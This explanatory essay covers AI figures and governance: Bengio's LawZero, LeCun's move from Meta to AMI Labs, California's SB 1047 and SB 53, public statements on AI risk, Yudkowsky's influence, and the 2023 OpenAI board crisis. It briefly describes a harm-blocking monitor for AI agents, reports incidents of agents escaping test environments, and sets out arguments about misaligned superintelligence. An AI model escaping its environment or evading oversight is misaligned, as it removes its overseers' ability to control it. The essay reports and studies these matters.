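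In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation that aims to build safer AI systems, with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of pursuing goals of its own. It could also supervise an AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if

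P(harm | action) > *t*,

where *t* is the highest risk that people are willing to accept.

LawZero can test this method on existing agents, so feedback can partly guide the work. It is harder to check whether the estimates would stay accurate for far more capable agents. Even if the method works, Bengio has no authority to make a frontier lab use it. His reputation probably helped him raise the money, and the project might not exist without him.

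### LeCun and Wang at Meta

LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of its research lab, FAIR, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. FAIR produced PyTorch, which became one of the most widely used tools for building neural networks. Researchers had alternatives, including Google's TensorFlow, but many preferred PyTorch.

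LeCun's title gave him less control over Meta's products than it might suggest. He told the Financial Times, in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, that FAIR had offered the product teams promising new ideas, but the teams chose safe and proven ones. He had also had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first version of Llama.

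Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with misleading benchmark results. LeCun said the team had used different versions of the model for different tests, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence" in everyone involved. In June, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI teams, including FAIR, under Alexandr Wang, who joined as part of a $14.3 billion deal with his company, Scale AI.

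Wang dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has no degree. He co-founded Scale AI, which labels training data and evaluates models. Goldman (2025) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Meta had chosen someone who was not a computer scientist to lead a staff full of them. Zuckerberg had worked with Wang for several years and called him the most impressive founder of his generation.

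Wang shared the scientific direction of the new group with Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg named chief scientist in July. Zhao has a doctorate and had helped build ChatGPT and OpenAI's first reasoning model. LeCun stayed on as chief scientist of FAIR but now reported to Wang, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Wagner (2025) in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*. He had previously reported to Meta's chief product officer. In October, Meta's layoffs fell disproportionately on FAIR, according to Storyboard18.

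LeCun called Wang young and inexperienced in research, though he also said Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know. He denied that Wang gave him orders. Futurism quotes him as saying, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." But a manager who controls budgets and jobs can change what a laboratory does without telling researchers which experiments to run.

The two sides also disagreed about the technology. LeCun regards large language models as a dead end in the pursuit of superintelligence, and said some people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying so. He announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year (Channels TV, 2025). Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, took his exit as a sign that Zuckerberg had stopped looking for the next innovation and was copying ChatGPT.

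Meta would probably have concentrated on language models without Wang, since it was already building them and had fallen behind its rivals. Wang's appointment more clearly changed who ran the work. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so his confidence in someone matters more than their degrees or prizes. Even scientists with a Turing Award cannot overrule him, though they can leave more easily than most.

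### AMI Labs

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), develops "world models". These learn from video and spatial data, and LeCun hopes they will be able to remember, reason and plan. Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran a health technology start-up, is chief executive. LeCun is executive chairman, and told the Financial Times he was too disorganised and too old to run the company. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) states that he remains a professor at New York University.

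In March 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's value before the investment at $3.5 billion, so the new investors received a stake of about 23%. The company was less than three months old and had about a dozen employees, so it raised roughly $86 million per employee.

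Investors had no product to inspect, so they had to rely heavily on the founders' records. LeCun's Turing Award presumably helped, but so did his experience at Meta and the design for world models he had developed there. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on…* that only Thinking Machines Lab had raised more in a first round, at $2 billion. Its founder, Mira Murati, has neither a doctorate nor a Turing Award but had been OpenAI's chief technology officer.

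AMI Labs raised about 34 times as much as LawZero did at its launch. Turing Award winners founded both, so the prize cannot account for that gap. Unlike LawZero's donors, investors in AMI Labs hope to make a profit.

AMI Labs has not yet shown that LeCun is right about language models. In September 2026, one of its vice presidents said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM…* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study LeCun and Randall Balestriero released in October, in which a small model with well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. That result supports part of his argument, but AMI Labs would have to build useful systems to change what other companies do. Other start-ups, such as Fei-Fei Li's World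 Labs, were also working on world models, so this research would have continued without him.

### The fight over California's SB 1047

All three scientists took sides on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

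Hinton and Bengio supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024, they joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter that called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. LeCun opposed it, as did his employer, Meta, which released models for anyone to download and feared liability for what other people did with them. Google, OpenAI, several investors, and the prominent AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng also opposed it.

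Wiener then weakened the bill, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill, and more than 100 current and former AI company employees urged the governor to sign it. Nancy Pelosi, former speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill and cited Li, whom she called California's top AI academic.

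Both houses passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings or for critical decisions. Hinton won the Nobel Prize nine days after the veto.

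Newsom asked Li and two other academics to help design a different approach. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, with similar measures, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
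| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
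| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that caused harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 still uses a threshold based on computing power, even though that was Newsom's main criticism of SB 1047. It drops SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and broad duty to prevent disasters. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the threshold, although he may have found the threshold easier to accept in a less demanding law.

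Hinton and Bengio may have helped the first bill get through the legislature, but Wiener had other allies, and nobody can tell how many votes the two scientists changed. The governor could reject their advice without appearing to reject science, because other eminent scientists agreed with him. Li had no Turing Award, but she was a Stanford professor who had done important work on image recognition. Unlike the bill's supporters, she also gained a direct role in designing the alternative.

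### Statements with famous signatories

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed, along with Russell and Musk. Neither LeCun nor Hinton, who was still at Google, signed. No frontier lab announced a pause in response.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories called for the risk to be a global priority but did not ask any company to take specific action.

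In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Among employees of the three leading labs, only six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI signed this time, and none of them was a company leader, according to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai did sign.

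The Center for AI Safety led a narrower campaign in November 2026. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also said the company had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) traces the charge about safety pledges to February, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

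| Statement | Which of the three signed | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Bengio | Six-month pause on more powerful models | No lab announced a pause |
| May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio | Make extinction risk a global priority | Britain held a summit in November |
| October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio | Ban superintelligence until safe and publicly supported | No government had adopted a ban a year later |
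| November 2026 | None on the list at launch | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power | Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day |

Company leaders signed the statement that required the least of them, a single sentence published in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah of Anthropic among the statement's supporters. Three years later, the organisation that published the statement was campaigning against Anthropic.

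The May 2023 statement may also have had the most effect, because it made extinction risk easier for politicians to discuss in public. But the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the leading labs before it appeared, so he might have called the Bletchley summit anyway.

The November 2026 list had about 90 signatories when it appeared, including six winners of a Nobel Prize, Turing Award or Fields Medal. Three were Fields medallists, whose prizes for mathematics do not make them experts on whether a company has kept its promises. Oliver Hart's Nobel Prize in economics was for work on contracts, which is more relevant. Other signatories, such as the former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger, had none of these prizes but had worked at a frontier lab.

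The organisers also stressed how much the signatories disagreed about other subjects. The signatories ranged from people who want to halt AI development to Guillaume Verdon, who wants to accelerate it. Agreement among such different people is harder to dismiss as the view of one camp, though they could have signed for different reasons. Some also had competing interests. Dan Hendrycks, for example, runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised Musk's AI company, xAI.

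The statement had about 430 signatures on the evening after publication (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) and more than 1,000 five days later. But the share sale raised over $81 billion, the most in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Companies normally collect most large investors' orders before trading begins, so a statement published the day before had little chance of stopping the sale. It might have more effect on recruitment or legislation, but that would take longer to see.

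### Do famous names change people's minds?

A few days after the May 2023 statement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled about 2,400 American adults and found that 59% supported it. The poll did not measure how the signatories affected that support, which would require showing the statement with the famous names to one randomly chosen group and without them to another.

The closest experiment on legislators tested expert information instead of signatures. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails contained expert information about AI, others told a story, and others had only basic content. The researchers measured engagement, for example whether legislators clicked on a link. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than the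 basic message, though a click shows only interest and doesn't show that a legislator will vote differently.

Endorsements by respected scientific bodies can also backfire. Floyd Zhang showed 4,260 Americans either a message about the journal Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election or an unrelated message. The endorsement sharply reduced trust in Nature among Donald Trump's supporters and did little to change opinions of the candidates. AI safety divides American voters less along party lines than a presidential election does, so a statement about AI might damage trust less.

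Messages about scientific agreement have had modest effects on public opinion about climate change. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change corrected their estimates of that agreement and slightly increased their worry. It did not increase their support for public action. AI researchers are much more divided, so a statement about AI cannot truthfully claim that much agreement.

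### Can neural network experts forecast AI's effects on society?

One objection to these appeals is that building neural networks does not teach people to forecast how society will use them. In 2016, Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Demand for radiologists kept growing, and he later said he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing. Even when software reads scans well, hospitals must decide how to use it, and radiologists do other work too.

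LeCun has made mistaken predictions about the technology. In January 2022, he said that models trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. Language models could answer questions about this by the end of that year. Bengio said in 2019 that human-level AI might take a very long time, but by 2023 he thought it could be as little as five years away.

In their defence, most other people forecast AI progress no better. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' typical answer was 8.6%, and the superforecasters' was 2.3%. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

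Part of any forecast of disaster also concerns how neural networks behave. The probability that AI escapes human control can be written as

P(disaster) = P(very capable AI) × P(harmful goals, given such AI) × P(people fail to stop it, given both).

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have relevant expertise on the first two terms. The third depends on companies, governments and security staff, and a Turing Award is little evidence of expertise about them. This limit applies to the three men's reassurances as well as their warnings. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun attributes recent incidents of AI agents escaping their test environments to bad design and calls them "totally preventable". He may be right, but whether companies will prevent them depends more on management and competition than on neural networks.

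The prize also cannot settle which of its winners is right. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried about AI, while LeCun is not. Suppose that each of them independently has a probability *p* of being right about whether the danger is serious. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

*p*²(1 − *p*) : *p*(1 − *p*)², which simplifies to *p* : (1 − *p*).

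If three experts each independently have a 60% chance of being right and they split two to one, the majority also has a 60% chance of being right, the same as one expert alone. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not fully independent, since LeCun did postdoctoral research in Hinton's laboratory and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs.

A larger survey better shows what researchers believe, although not whether they are right. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

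Readers can also ask what an expert stands to gain. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun told people not to listen to AI chief executives about jobs, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. LeCun has an interest too, since AMI Labs will be worth more if customers and investors lose faith in language models. Hinton no longer works for an AI company. Bengio's LawZero is a non-profit, but donors are more likely to support it if they think AI is dangerous.

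## Eliezer Yudkowsky's influence without a degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky had no scientific reputation when he took up the dangers of AI, more than two decades before Geoffrey Hinton, already a famous scientist, began warning the public about them. Yudkowsky left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems, never attended high school or college, and has never held a university post. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited him with helping to bring about both DeepMind and OpenAI. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop companies like these from training more powerful models.

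### The argument

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own design could quickly become far more intelligent than people. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky took up the idea and asked what goals such a machine would have.

Yudkowsky explained his reasoning in a 2011 interview. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the laws of physics allow minds much faster than ours. Human minds are also a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so nobody should assume that a machine would share human values. It wouldn't adopt them later, either. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A machine that can rewrite itself has the same reason to keep its original goals, so its designers have to get them right before it becomes powerful. He called a machine with suitable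 goals "friendly AI".

Yudkowsky admitted he could not prove the step about goals, because existing theories of rational choice failed when applied to an agent that changes its own reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson disputed another step, that an AI could improve itself very quickly, and in late 2008 the two debated it in a long series of blog posts that later became a book. Carlsmith would class most of this as conceptual research, so Yudkowsky could not get people to listen by scoring well on a benchmark, as an unknown engineer might.

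### How the ideas spread

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to Globaia. The investor Peter Thiel helped pay for it.

Few people joined Yudkowsky initially. He said in 2011 that he had spent years trying to interest others in AI before deciding that he had to teach them the basics of good reasoning first. He began with essays on probability and common errors of judgement for Overcoming Bias, a blog he wrote with Hanson, sponsored by an Oxford institute. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum where anyone could post and comment. He also wrote a free online Harry Potter novel whose hero applies the scientific method to magic.

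Zack Davis, an early member of this community, has published his correspondence and a recorded 2025 conversation with Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter. Michael Vassar, who used to run the institute, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, also took part. Taylor thought Yudkowsky had wanted at least 20 people he could discuss AI with sensibly. LessWrong banned the subject at first, and she thought this was a good strategy because it made him look less like a propagandist.

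Davis compares Yudkowsky with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who was much better known for predicting superhuman AI. Davis thinks Kurzweil's promises of immortality reminded people of religion, while Yudkowsky's essays about evidence and probability appealed to programmers. Vassar said people came to trust Yudkowsky because they could check his arguments. "Well, not these days," Davis replied, suggesting that some readers now defer to Yudkowsky's reputation instead.

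Several people from this community later gained money or position in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became a major donor to AI safety and invested in DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who wrote a 2014 paper with Yudkowsky and others, later worked at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training models from human feedback. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes Yudkowsky as a key influence on effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of AI safety research. Fellowships such as MATS grew out of the same community. But the people who took Yudkowsky's ideas into labs and boardrooms often had advantages he lacked, such as Christiano's doctorate and Tallinn's fortune.

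### The introduction to Peter Thiel

According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, Thiel. Two of those founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, had doctorates. According to TIME, Legg had written a prize-winning thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" and met Hassabis in 2009 while both were researchers at University College London. They started DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman.

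Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis extensively for a biography, said at an event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis met Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. They talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, and Thiel, a strong player, invited him to his house the next day to discuss the company. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) instead places the chess conversation at a party at Thiel's home. Thiel invested about $2.25 million.

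Hassabis credits his success to planning. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said, because he knew that Thiel loved chess. He was so determined that he would probably have found a way to speak to Thiel without a personal introduction. The Summit would have been harder to replace. In McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls that he pitched a few other venture capitalists that year and they were "quite confused". Mallaby says he had no plan B.

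A rough calculation shows why the introduction and the Summit need separate answers. Let *m* be the chance that Hassabis would have met Thiel anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind had a 60% chance of getting started if he met Thiel and a 10% chance if he didn't. Help that guaranteed a meeting would then have raised the chance by

(1 − *m*) × (0.6 − 0.1).

If Hassabis was already at the Summit and *m* was 90%, an introduction added only 5 percentage points. If *m* would have been 30% without any Summit, the event added 35 points. Yudkowsky shares the credit for those 35 points with the institute's staff and Thiel, whose money supported the conference.

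Hassabis might also have reached Thiel's fund another way. According to Shortform's (2026) summary of a Mallaby interview, Luke Nosek, a partner at the fund, championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end. Other investors joined later, including Tallinn, who took part in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography. Without the Summit, DeepMind would probably have started later or with less money, and its founders might have stayed in academic research. Deep learning would have advanced anyway, since the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough came from Hinton's group in Toronto.

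### Altman's statement about OpenAI

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He said Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (quoted in Smoking Robot, 2023).

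Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he is a good witness to why it began, though not to how DeepMind raised its money. He also had a motive to exaggerate Yudkowsky's influence, because Yudkowsky had been accusing people like him of endangering humanity. Telling a critic that he caused what he fears is an effective taunt, and Smoking Robot interprets the post as Altman hitting back. Altman gave no details of how Yudkowsky affected the decision to start OpenAI.

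His claim is still plausible. Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on it (Fortune (2025)). When so few people took the idea seriously, one persistent writer could have influenced many of them.

But OpenAI's founders had other reasons to start a lab. According to Mallaby, Elon Musk became interested in AI after Hassabis warned him that a hostile AI could follow people to Mars. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, lost to Google, and then set up a rival with Altman. Both men had publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* by early 2015. Yudkowsky's work influenced that book, and Musk had met Hassabis because Thiel funded them both, so some of Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI may have been indirect.

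Without Yudkowsky, someone would probably still have started a well-funded competitor to Google within a few years, because deep learning was working and Google had hired many of the best researchers. But that company might not have begun as a non-profit that promised to protect humanity. Mallaby says the founders of all the early AI labs talked about the need to avoid destroying humanity, and they probably got some of that language from Yudkowsky and his readers.

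Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". But as late as 2011, he himself hoped to work out a theory of safe self-improvement, then build a self-improving AI and run it. The labs adopted his ambition to build such a machine but did not wait for the theory. Some of his readers defend the labs, arguing that without DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that cared even less about safety would be leading the field.

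Yudkowsky's subject has become mainstream. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that industry leaders now talk openly of an intelligence explosion, and that Hassabis has described humanity as "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Most of these leaders are still building the technology that Yudkowsky wants to halt.

### Bostrom and Russell

Bostrom and Stuart Russell made related arguments from well-known universities. Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which sponsored the Overcoming Bias blog. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's standard textbooks.

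| | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | None | PhD in philosophy | PhD in computer science |
| Position | MIRI, which he co-founded | Professor at Oxford until 2024 | Professor at Berkeley |
| Best-known early work on AI | Essays and forum posts | *Superintelligence* | A university textbook |
| Main early readers | Programmers, students and a few investors | Academics, investors and policy experts | Computer science students |

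Russell could reach students who would never have looked for Yudkowsky's essays. The 2009 edition of his textbook summarises Yudkowsky's proposal that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while expecting their designs to contain mistakes and the machine to change over time. It also gives the objection that there may be limits on how efficiently any algorithm can solve certain problems, and that these could prevent an intelligence explosion. Russell's position also helped him reach politicians. In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

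Bostrom's book reached famous scientists and wealthy investors. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk attacking the argument, names Stephen Hawking and Musk among the people the argument had persuaded. Bostrom was not the only influence on Hawking, who had published a warning about AI with Russell and two physicists two months before the book came out.

Both professors also gave Yudkowsky some academic credibility. Bostrom co-edited a 2008 Oxford University Press book that included two chapters by Yudkowsky, and he and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter together for a Cambridge handbook. A civil servant could cite either book more comfortably than a blog.

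Bostrom and Russell would probably have written about the subject without Yudkowsky. Bostrom published a paper on superintelligence in 1998, and Russell asked in the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, what would happen if AI research succeeded. Yudkowsky's more distinctive achievement was to gather people who wanted to spend their careers on the problem.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

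Yudkowsky began to seek a much wider audience in 2023. In a Time magazine article, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. The next day, Yudkowsky said that he had thought governments were very unlikely to agree to a halt, but that friends kept telling him people outside the technology industry were more open to the idea.

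Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system acquires in training, and that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would kill everyone. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Soares has a bachelor's degree and, like Yudkowsky, no doctorate.

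The book became a New York Times bestseller. The newspaper had profiled Yudkowsky just before publication, in Roose's *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Vassar told Metz that the book existed because he and Yudkowsky had found ordinary people more receptive to the argument than educated elites.

Some people who share Yudkowsky's concern about AI disliked the book. Taylor said not everything in it was right, although she compared its first part to popular science. Davis called it propaganda for the public and policymakers. Some sympathisers also worry that if today's language models don't lead to superintelligence, people will dismiss the danger even if a later kind of AI is just as threatening.

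The book's effect on policy is much harder to find than its effect on public debate. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video of his visits to several experts, including Yudkowsky, to ask whether AI might endanger humanity. The post appears in an essay by Gyges (2026), a hostile critic who says Yudkowsky is advising Sanders and objects to Yudkowsky having any part in policy. So someone without a degree can get a senator's attention, at least after becoming famous. But no government has agreed to the halt Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

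Other events that autumn had separate origins. California's legislature passed SB 53 before the book appeared. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence five weeks after the book, but the institute had been campaigning for a pause since 2023. The book may have won some support for that ban without being the reason anyone proposed it.

### Did he need peer review?

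Critics see signs of Yudkowsky's lack of academic training in his work. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing, although he considered it part of Yudkowsky's charm. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he knew practically no advanced mathematics by a real mathematician's standard, even though his research depended on it.

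One of his best-known claims also went uncorrected for years. He argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the range of possible minds, so an AI might pass from one level to the other almost at once. Bostrom repeated the point in *Superintelligence*. Language models have instead spent several years around human level, and Taylor recalls Yudkowsky recently admitting that he was wrong. Davis complains that Yudkowsky and others now think it naive to expect them to explain why their new views seem to contradict their old ones. Authors who publish on forums can ignore critics much more easily than authors who need a referee's approval.

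His defenders can reply that universities would not have supported this work. Yudkowsky argued that academics choose problems that will reliably produce their next publication and so avoid important questions that might lead nowhere. Altman's memory of how people reacted to AGI in 2014 supports him. Legg's thesis and Bostrom's institute show that universities did support some work on the subject, but Yudkowsky couldn't have applied for a doctorate or a research post without several more years of education.

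Yudkowsky did get serious criticism outside the universities. Hanson, an economics professor, argued with him at length in public. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities for donors, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend donating to the institute. MIRI researchers also submitted some work to academic workshops, including a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others on designing an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down.

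Peer reviewers might have made Yudkowsky define his terms more carefully and improve his mathematics. They would have had much more trouble judging his main prediction. In 2008 nobody could run an experiment to find out how quickly AI would pass human ability, so referees would have had to rely on their own opinions.

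## The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman

Unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky, who could only try to persuade the people who ran AI companies, OpenAI's directors could dismiss one. On 17 November 2023, four of them removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. The directors had formal authority over who led OpenAI, but its employees and its main investor, Microsoft, had enough leverage to make them reverse the decision.

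### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit company beneath it in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board governed both, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reports that Microsoft had invested $13 billion. Microsoft also supplied much of the compute, but because it had invested in the for-profit company, it had no vote on the non-profit's board.

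The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a removal required five votes. Three directors left that year, which reduced the votes needed to four.

The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who owned no shares in the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman, and all four votes were needed.

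Only Sutskever had outstanding scientific credentials. He was one of the two students who won the 2012 ImageNet contest with Geoffrey Hinton. Altman had left Stanford without a degree.

### The five days

The directors fired Altman on a video call on Friday, minutes before they told the public. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

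On Saturday, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever later testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. That weekend, the directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

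Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati tried to rehire him. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft "together with colleagues" (Microsoft (2023)).

In a letter on Monday, employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and stepped down. Eventually, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

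Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Toner and McCauley left. Sutskever also lost his seat, as Altman confirmed when he formally returned on 29 November (Fortune (2023)). Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

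### What later evidence changed

Early reports suggested that the board had dismissed Altman because of a dispute over AI safety, his commercial ambitions, or a secret research breakthrough. Better evidence came from an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale and from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (DW), but by then most of the people involved had testified under oath.

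Toner told the court that the dismissal had no single cause. The directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Those discussions began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns (Fortune (2026)). She had also said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. Safety therefore mattered to her partly as a test of whether the board could believe him.

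Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those directors because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if Altman heard about them.

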